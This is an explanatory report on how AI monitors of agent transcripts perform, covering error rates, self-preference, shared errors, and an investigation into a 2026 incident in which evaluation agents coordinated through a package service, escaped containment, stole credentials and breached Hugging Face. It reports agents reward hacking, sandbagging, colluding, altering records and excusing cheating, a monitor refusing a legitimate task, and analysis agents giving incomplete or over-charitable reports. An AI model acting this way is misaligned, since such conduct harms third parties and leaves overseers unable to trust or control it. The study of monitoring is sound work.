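| Recall falls from 98% to 78% | 5,730 | 0.8% |
| False positive rate rises from 5% to 6% | 6,920 | 2.1% |
| False positive rate falls from 5% to 4% | 4,940 | −0.1% |

When a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a large fall in recall has little effect on the estimate, but one extra percentage point on the false positive rate doubles it. Even without any shift, MALT's 1,014 harmless transcripts are too few to measure that rate precisely enough. If the measured rate is 5%, the real rate could be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.3%, which is too wide a range for estimating such a rare behaviour. The range would be narrow enough for a common behaviour. If 30% of runs were bad and the real false positive rate were 6.3% instead of the measured 5%, the estimate would be 31%.

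Two remedies avoid most of this problem. The first is to compare the number of flags across periods. If the monitor's error rates stay the same from month to month, a rise in flags reflects a real rise in bad runs, even if nobody knows the exact false positive rate. The second is to have people check a random sample of the flagged runs. If reviewers read 300 of the 5,930 and found about 50 real cases, the company could estimate that roughly 1% of all runs were bad, give or take a quarter of a percentage point. This estimate still requires the monitor's recall, but not its false positive rate.

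Recall is much harder to check in use. With 98% recall, the 94,070 runs that the monitor didn't flag would contain 20 bad ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 4,700 of them to find one. At 78% recall, it would take about 430. A company could read a thousand unflagged runs, find no bad ones, and still not know whether its monitor misses 2% of bad runs or a much larger share.

### Some kinds of misbehaviour are harder to catch

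MALT covers long tasks by agents. For shorter work, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehaviour, so a monitor can't do well just by reacting to the subject. The pairs fall into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations**, such as code with a security hole. The researchers took these from existing collections that had a good and a bad response to each request.
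- **Sycophancy and bias**, where a hint in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it.
- **Specification gaming**, a category that includes reward hacking. They added loopholes to tasks without telling the model to cheat, and kept a case only if two experts agreed that the model had exploited the loophole.

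Models that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation between the miss rate and the false alarm rate was −0.54, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no relationship. The trade-off isn't fixed, since a few models, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, kept both rates fairly low. Because monitoring has to be affordable, the researchers mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Stronger models might do better.

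Safety violations were the easiest for monitors to catch. Monitors missed many cases in which a hint had changed the answer, although they raised few false alarms about this. The misses are a problem for source tracing, because a hint that changes an answer is one of its sources. The researchers suggest that the effect of a hint may be spread through the whole response, so that no single sentence reveals it.

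Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor on insecure code cut its miss rate on similar code from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. A monitor trained on 153,581 examples of many kinds still missed 70% of cases in a type of specification gaming that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 49% before any training. Training can therefore make a monitor very good at catching problems like the developer's own examples but worse at catching others.

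### When two monitors read the same reasoning

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, planted hints in questions about maths, science and ethics, and had monitors read the answering models' reasoning. GPT-4o-mini flagged far more of it than GPT-5-nano did. Both read the same reasoning, so the choice of monitor alone could determine whether a model appeared to misbehave often or rarely.

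The study's figures for the monitors' accuracy are less reliable. For the model Qwen3-14B, it reports that on average 2.3% of all answers were influenced ones that the main monitor missed, and 54.7% were false alarms. The researchers estimated these figures instead of counting the cases. For false alarms, they multiplied the share of answers that the monitor flagged by the share that the hint hadn't changed, which works only if the monitor flags changed and unchanged answers equally often.

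For example, suppose a hint changes 20% of answers and the monitor flags exactly those. The monitor makes no errors, but the formula gives 20% × 80% = 16% false alarms and 80% × 20% = 16% misses.

The monitor was probably too sensitive, though. The false alarm figure can't be higher than the share of answers flagged, so the monitor must have flagged at least 54.7% of Qwen3-14B's answers. The hints changed only about 20–27% of answers, so by the study's own standard the monitor wrongly flagged more than a quarter of all answers.

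Some false alarms are errors about sources. In one, the prompt contained metadata that listed the answer as C. The model noticed the conflict, wrote that the metadata might be wrong, and kept its own answer, B. The monitor reported that the model had relied on the metadata. The same error in the revenue example would be to report the press release as the source of the 20% because the model had mentioned it while rejecting it.

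### Reports that have to quote evidence

One response to such errors is to make the monitor justify its verdict in a fixed format. Yang, Wu and colleagues propose a method called MoME, in which the monitor works through a checklist of eight kinds of misbehaviour and marks whether each is present. Its report gives the category and severity of each problem, exact quotations, a short rationale and a confidence score, so a reviewer can go straight to the disputed sentence. In the metadata case, quoting the model's doubts would have exposed the mistake.

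The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to write these reports, using 7,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect report on the same reasoning. The trained monitor got the best scores on six of the eight kinds of hint. It did worse than several other monitors, including the untrained Qwen3-4B, on hints that presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access. A security team would probably care about this kind most.

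These scores combine the calculated rates for misses and false alarms, so they have the same flaw. A monitor can also score well without flagging anything. If a hint changes 20% of answers, such a monitor has a miss figure of 20% and no false alarms, which gives it a score of 89 out of 100, higher than many of the published scores. Every monitor in the comparison used the MoME format, so the results can't show whether the format makes verdicts more accurate.

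In a more direct test, Yang, Hu and colleagues compared monitors that gave only a yes or no with monitors that also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour. For safety violations, quoting evidence reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because a monitor that has to look for a damning passage will usually find something that resembles one. For answers changed by a hint, quoting evidence helped very little. Structured reports are worth having because people can check them, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they are right more often.

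### Long transcripts

Length is a separate source of error. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models as monitors of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. The researchers padded the transcripts with extra email and file searches to lengths of more than 50,000 tokens. In the bad versions, they hid one of four problems:

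- a payment to an address that differs from the right one by a single letter
- a payment to the wrong person, when the user had named the recipient only by role
- a large forbidden payment split into several small ones
- a payment from a budget that the user had ruled out

The monitor scored each transcript from 1 (harmless) to 5 (suspicious). The researchers subtracted the average score for harmless transcripts from the average for bad ones, so a gap near zero means the scores don't distinguish the two kinds of transcript. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank as transcripts got longer and almost disappeared above 50,000 tokens. In some long transcripts, monitors gave the harmless version the higher score.

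To fix this, the researchers had one model read the full transcript and write a *ledger*, a short neutral list of the relevant facts. A second model read only the ledger and gave the score. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 points for most of the problems, even in the longest transcripts.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting the work, because the ledger method also had more specific instructions. The researchers wrote a separate set for each of the four problems, specifying what kind of fact the first model should extract. The ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious, and its instructions said that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. In practice, an investigator often doesn't know which problem to look for.

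The ledger did reduce refusals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge the split payments directly, it refused every time in transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens, and at least 80% of the time in longer ones. The researchers think it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. Asking it neutrally to extract facts from a log avoided this, but the neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong with the payments, so the second model gave them low scores.

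Dividing a transcript into chunks, as METR does, also keeps each reading short, but it could miss a forbidden payment whose parts fall in different chunks. Stein, Brown and colleagues similarly point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one transcript at a time miss failures visible only across several, such as a campaign of misuse spread over many sessions.

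The transcripts in these tests are short by current standards. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens, at least 20 times the 50,000 at which Sonnet 4.5 stopped distinguishing good runs from bad. Newer models may handle long transcripts better, but a monitor's score on short ones is weak evidence that they do.

### How far labelled cases resemble real ones

The recall figures for natural reward hacking cover only the cases that someone found. METR searched using odd scores, telltale words and automated classification, so the test could be missing hacks that produced a normal score and used none of those words. These could also be among the 8,229 transcripts that nobody reviewed. Monitors may do worse on such hacks than on the test cases, especially if the monitors tend to miss the same things as the model that helped with the search.

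The sandbagging figures come mostly from staged runs. METR warns that the staged sandbagging is often obvious, and that a model might hide its intentions better with practice or training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all of the staged runs, because the other models METR tried followed the instructions less consistently. METR's edited reasoning also includes open statements of intent, such as "I want to sabotage this task", which a model that was really sandbagging might never write. METR therefore considers a strong result on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks, and advises against relying on transcripts alone to catch sandbagging. Comparing a model's results across many tasks may work better.

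Staged cases are still useful for finding out what a monitor can't do. A monitor that misses openly announced sabotage will probably miss unannounced sabotage too. Staged cases also come with a known answer, whereas people who read a natural transcript may disagree about whether an agent cheated or misunderstood the task.

To get closer to ordinary conditions, Hall and Thompson used a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. These runs don't depend on a researcher's idea of how a model would misbehave, but their labels still depend on what people can recognise in a transcript. In source tracing, the transcript often doesn't show which sources the model used, so a careful human label could be as wrong as the monitor's. The hint cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench* avoid this problem because the researchers also had the model's answer without the hint.

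## Does a monitor make the same mistakes as the model it watches?

A monitor is unlikely to catch a mistake that it would have made itself. Suppose a news article wrongly gave the firm's 2025 revenue growth as 30%, and both models learned that figure in training. The monitored model might answer "30%" from memory, and the monitor might accept it because it looks familiar. A monitor that wasn't trained on the article would have more reason to check documents A and B.

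Overlaps like this are likely because developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn them into assistants. Some also use one model's judgements to train another. The monitor may be closely related to the model it monitors, as when AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra. Some coding agents review their own work.

### Models that judge their own work

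In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. Each model chose the better of two summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model, without being told who wrote which. The models tended to choose their own summaries, a bias called *self-preference*.

A model's own summaries might be better, but that can't explain the whole result. If two models compared their summaries on quality alone, and agreed about quality, the rates at which they preferred their own would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models.

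GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models that got better at it showed more self-preference. These models are now old, and some of their choices depended on the order of the summaries more than their content. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the researchers swapped the two summaries.

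*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases where a model rightly prefers its own answer from cases where it prefers its own answer even though it is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. But when capable models got a task wrong, they favoured their own wrong answers more strongly than weaker models did. Writing a long chain of thought before judging reduced this bias.

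Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, held quality constant by having models judge the same action in different parts of a conversation. They tested ten models on coding and computer tasks. In one format, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In another, the action appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user then asked about it. In a third, the model acted and rated the action in a single response.

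The researchers measured how well the ratings separated code changes that passed the software's tests from those that failed. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen passing change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up and 0.89 in a single response. The models mostly overrated their failing code.

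In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. More reasoning did not consistently help, unlike in the 2025 study. The effect depended on whether the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action. When models rated another model's code in the follow-up format, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored examples from other models could therefore greatly overestimate its reliability.

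The remedy is to have the monitor judge the work in a new conversation. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse work from the original run. The new conversation also lacks the stored state that Afendulev and colleagues found a model uses to report its sources. An investigator may therefore want to ask in the original conversation where the 20% came from, and in a new one whether the answer is right. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long runs is uncertain.

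### Different models, same errors

A new conversation doesn't help if the monitor lacks the knowledge to see the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
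|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on HuggingFace than models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. Accurate models from different companies can therefore share many errors. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them.

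The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting. But test writers usually include one or two that look right, and people choose those too, so some of the agreement probably comes from the questions.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge other models' answers, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. If the judge and the other model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct.

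Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges generally favour models that resemble them. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An older measure corrects for this:

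```
similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement)
             / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because the models most similar to a good judge tend to be good as well. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions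 of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, errors became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. If that trend has continued, today's best monitors may share more errors with the models they watch than the 2025 figures suggest. But both studies used exam questions, and errors may overlap more or less in a monitor's main task, which is to notice misconduct or a wrong source in a transcript.

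### What shared errors cost

Suppose a company runs two monitors, and each misses 10% of bad runs. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of bad runs. If the misses have a correlation *r*, the share is:

```
missed by both = 0.10 × 0.10 + r × 0.10 × 0.90

with r = 0.5:    0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%
```

| Correlation between misses | Bad runs missed by both | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
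|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A company that expected to miss 10 out of 1,000 bad runs would miss 55 if the correlation were 0.5. The leaderboard results don't measure the correlation used in this formula. The 60% on Helm, for instance, is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong.

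A company can estimate the correlation between two monitors' misses by running both on cases that people have labelled. On the 103 natural cases of reward hacking in METR's dataset, two such monitors would share about one miss if their misses were unrelated, and about six if the correlation were 0.5. Better monitors would each miss only two or three of the 103, so the company would need many more cases.

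### When the monitor accepts an excuse

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) present a tool that helps people find misbehaviour without asking a model to judge it. While studying reward hacking, they had noticed that monitors often let an agent's cheating pass if the agent gave a sophisticated justification, perhaps because developers train agents and monitors in similar ways. One agent, for example, added special handling to a program and explained in a comment that this matched "historical tests". There was no earlier behaviour to preserve, so the explanation was false, but a monitor that accepted it would mistake the special handling for careful engineering.

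A monitor can also supply the innocent explanation itself. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a coding agent's use of `git log`, a command that lists a project's earlier changes. The agent was looking for the official solution to its task, but Claude called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the cheating only after the researchers described the trick. This was a single case, and a person might have made the same mistake, because programmers use the command routinely.

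Hodoscope looks for actions that are much more common in one group of transcripts than in others, such as runs by one model compared with runs by several others on the same tasks:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent purpose. It leaves out file names and other details, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
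2. Software converts the summaries to embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each point on the map, it calculates how densely one group's actions cluster there and subtracts the average density for the other groups. Areas where the group stands out appear in red.
4. A person clicks on points in the red areas, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

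The researchers found a new problem this way in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a project and has agents rewrite it. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of actions that searched the project's history, where the agent found the original code and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

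Hodoscope can also put the actions in a suggested order for review. The researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case of cheating:

| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks with no honest solution) | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (real software bugs) | 3 | 4 | 29 |

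Hodoscope saved a lot of reading in all three tests, but comparing groups made a large difference in only one. In the other two, starting with the densest clusters of actions worked almost as well.

A model still writes the summaries, and it could repeat an agent's excuse as the apparent purpose. That mistake matters less here than in a verdict, because the summary mainly determines where an action appears on the map, and the reviewer can read the original. A more serious limitation is that the comparison depends on the groups behaving differently, so if every model uses the same trick equally often, no group stands out. A trick that appears in only one run may not form a visible cluster either.

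Examples found with Hodoscope don't always improve an ordinary monitor. When the researchers added six of them to the monitor's instructions, GPT-4.1's recall at a 5% false positive rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus too narrowly on those tricks.

### Making a monitor more independent

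Using a model from another developer avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, but so does starting a new conversation with the same model. The leaderboard results suggest that changing developers reduces shared errors only modestly. A company choosing a second monitor would do better to compare which of its own labelled cases each candidate misses than to choose by developer.

**Withholding the monitored model's reasoning** has had mixed results. AISI's monitor missed far fewer violations without it, while METR's monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging. Both tests removed all the reasoning, including any confessions, so they don't show how a monitor would do if it saw everything except the excuses. Excuses also appear in code comments and final messages, which are hard to remove without deleting evidence. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without,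 and have a person review the cases where they disagree.

Requiring quotations from the monitor lets ordinary software catch invented evidence, but in Yang, Hu and colleagues' tests it also led to more false alarms about safety violations. It does little about a blind spot the monitor shares with the model it watches, because the monitor has nothing to quote when it doesn't detect a problem.

Investigators can check a monitor's report against **records that no model writes**. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that Simon Willison, a technology blogger, would rather have detailed logs of what an agent does, analysed with ordinary tools, than depend on AI monitors. He warns that a model may try to mislead the monitor if it suspects another AI is watching it. Inc. Russia reports that he means logs of network activity, and that he thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic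 monitored its networks closely enough.

Willison's opinion is based on this year's incidents, not on a test comparing logs with monitors. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But it argues that decades-old security methods will not be enough as agents become more capable.

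Logs also have to contain the right events, and someone has to know what to look for. An agent that runs `git log` on files it already has may create no network traffic. A log of commands would include it, but in the SWE-bench test only 79 of one model's 4,006 actions used that command, and only someone who already suspected the trick would have had reason to search for them.

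## What happened when investigators relied on AI to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the required way, and on 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used this message board, mostly to look for ways to fool the program that scored their tasks. They reached the internet and found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into parts of the company's systems, mainly to find information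 about the scorer. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

OpenAI then let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and, in unusual detail, how they reached them.

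### The records and the means

The investigators' main records were about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. An agent posted a message by creating a directory with the message as its name. Directory names have a maximum length, so agents split files across hundreds or thousands of entries. After software joined the pieces, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

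The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They couldn't have read the transcripts themselves in that time, because a transcript of 5 million tokens has roughly 3.75 million words, which would take a person 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to run *analysis agents*, monitors that work through transcripts and write up findings on their own. One analysis agent often managed a large tree of others. The work used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR took no payment.

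OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would have taken about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last.

Much of the analysis came from twelve *sweeps*, each of which looked for one kind of behaviour:

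1. The investigators described the behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol read every part of every transcript and listed the most relevant entries. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up their context, and wrote a report.
4. The investigators read the report and checked some of the passages it relied on.

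Tools such as Docent work in a similar way, but here an agent also decided what to follow up. The last step was the bottleneck because the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures.

### Tracing messages from writer to reader

To reconstruct how information spread, the investigators had to establish who wrote each message and who read it. The name on a message wasn't enough, because any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. The transcripts provided better evidence:

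```
writer's transcript        message board          reader's transcript

a tool call creates  ──>   the message,    ──>    a tool output contains
the message                with a time            it, and the agent reacts
```

An agent that listed the board could receive thousands of messages at once, so the investigators counted a message as read only if the agent did something significant with it. From each context window, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. It summarised each message using the surrounding text, and the investigators used identifiers in the messages to match writers with readers.

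The resulting database had about 110,000 messages, more than the board itself contained. Wijk and colleagues think most of the extra messages were ones that agents tried and failed to post. Some messages also appeared twice because the matching had failed.

The order of events mattered too, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:10, with 20 steps between them, they would place the tenth step at about 10:05. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times also tend to cluster,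 so the test mostly covered stretches where nearby times made estimation easy.

This record sometimes let the investigators distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a directory as its personal mailbox, but nobody posted in it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without knowing about the first, since its reasoning described the mailbox as a possible new convention. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. The earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found came seven minutes later, when a fourth agent looked at the third mailbox, wrote that it would use this new convention, and created its own.

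The mailbox case is convincing because the fourth agent wrote down what it was copying. In most cases the record shows only that an agent read a message and then did something related. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how much each message had changed the reader's behaviour, but it judged this from the transcript. The investigators couldn't test these ratings by ablation for most of the agents, which ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

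### Estimating how much was missing

A message can be traced only if its writer's transcript is in the collection. The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, leaving out pieces of files, and had an analysis agent look for the writers. Fifteen of these were about the Hugging Face attack, and the agent found the writers of only three.

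OpenAI searched more carefully and found six of the fifteen, so the analysis agent had missed half of those it could have found. Using a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. This time it used a simpler rule and included every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's address.

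The larger collection changed the investigators' account. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of some project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

On the third visit, they sampled another 100 messages and repeated the search:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
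| Found the likely writer, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no writer | 1 |

(A more detailed breakdown in the investigators' report adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. A sample of 100 doesn't establish either figure quite so firmly, since sampling error alone means the first could be as low as about 95% and the second anywhere from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, that the agents lost 3–4% of their activity when their containers reset, is consistent with these results.

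The check worked well because it started from a different record. Reading the first 285 transcripts more closely would not have revealed that most of the activity was elsewhere. But a sample of messages can't measure what happened off the board, where agents also exchanged some information. The investigators' scans suggested that these exchanges were a small minority of the relevant communication.

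### What the analysis agents got wrong

The investigators describe several errors that they did not notice for some time:

- **Missing data.** An analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure.
- **Invented findings.** Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- **A misleadingly charitable account.** An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive.
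- **Missed cases.** Agents had altered some of the records that the investigators were reading, and a sweep for such alterations found 96 affected transcripts but missed several others that the investigators knew about.

Other results needed a lot of correction. A sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour found some useful examples, but many of its claims failed when checked.

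The charitable account was part of a pattern. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They worry that this made the agents' reasoning look more innocent, and their coordination more impressive, than they really were. Both effects are plausible because the agents wrote very excitedly about their discoveries and often gave reasons for continuing.

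Having a second analysis agent, running the same model, review the malicious code change did not help. It suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the agent that made the change had approval from the message board. But the board consisted of other agents, many of them involved in the attack, and they had no authority over Hugging Face's code. Both analysis agents were acting as monitors, and the second accepted more of the attacking agent's excuse than the first did.

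The lenient reading may sometimes be right. One agent considered loading code in a way that would look "less suspicious", which sounds like an attempt to deceive people. An analysis agent argued from the context that the first agent was only trying to get past an automated filter. Someone would have to read the surrounding transcript to settle this, but the investigators had delegated the reading because they lacked the time.

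### Why a thousand pages were hard to check

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators found the pages hard to understand, and the most important findings often didn't stand out.

If each page made three claims, and each claim took ten minutes to check against the transcripts, checking 1,000 pages would take 500 hours. To finish in six days, three people would each have to work nearly 28 hours a day.

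Ten minutes might also be too little. The agents wrote in a compressed style that was hard to follow out of context. The first message on the board, for example, was:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The agent was asking for ideas because the bug it had to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. A person checking an analysis agent's explanation of such a message has to search a very long transcript for the earlier work of the agent that wrote the message.

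Spot checks are also better at catching false statements than omissions or unclear explanations. A person who looks up a claimed difference between two datasets can discover that it isn't there. But a figure with missing data may contain no false statement to look up, and a sweep's report doesn't list the cases the sweep missed. The account of the malicious code change could also pass a check of its individual facts, because the problem was what it left unclear.

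The investigators had to rely substantially on the analysis agents' work, and some results in their report had little human checking. For instance, an analysis agent classified why 100 agents had joined the attack and labeled 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators warn that they did not have time to inspect these labels closely.

The investigators' own records also had gaps. They lost track of which agent wrote one passage they describe, and they no longer remember some of the searches they ran on the first visit. Another investigator would struggle to reproduce those parts of the work, even with the same data.

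Readers of the public report can check even less, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators paraphrased other passages. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Using a model that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the unreleased model powered almost all the rest. The investigators were therefore asking a model to report on copies of itself and their collaborators, in transcripts full of agents helping each other to cheat. They note that reading these transcripts could have made collusion more salient to the analysis agents.

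The investigators noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have detected it. The errors they describe, such as leaving out data or accepting an excuse, may just be poor work. But a dishonest agent could produce the same reports, and the investigators had few ways to tell the difference.

This matters more for some findings than for others. Software counted the messages on the board, and the investigators could check the main traces against specific tool calls. But the finding that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans came from GPT-5.6 Sol's sweeps, and a lenient or dishonest model would tend to report the same thing. The finding has some support, since OpenAI's researchers had the same impression and their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. A stronger check would have been to repeat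 that sweep with a model from another developer, or to have people read a random sample of the transcripts for such reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written better-calibrated reports. But they do not conclude that they should have worked without AI, and they call a similar investigation without it "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The realistic alternative was to read a few dozen excerpts and guess about the rest, which could have been worse, since even 285 selected transcripts had given them an incomplete account.

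The analysis agents suited some tasks better than others. Searching 1,300 transcripts for the author of a message is tedious, but once an agent has found the tool call, a person can check the result quickly. Properly checking an agent's judgment that an act was deceptive requires a person to read the context again, so delegating that judgment saves less time.

### Would a monitor have raised the alarm earlier?

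A monitor might have caught the events as they happened, before investigators had to reconstruct them. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the system in place by late August would have detected the initial activity and alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

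The timing is plausible because more than two days passed between the first messages on the board and the break-in, and the agents often wrote openly that they were cheating or acting outside their task. But OpenAI was testing a later system on an incident it had already studied, and for its retrospective analysis it had used what it learned to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore a weaker guide to how the monitors would perform in the next incident.

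An alert for one incident also doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitor would raise. Before OpenAI released its report, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argued that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he points out that finding misconduct in one run is different from producing useful alerts across millions of runs. His objection doesn't show that OpenAI's claim is wrong, but answering it would require knowing the monitor's false positive rate on ordinary evaluations.

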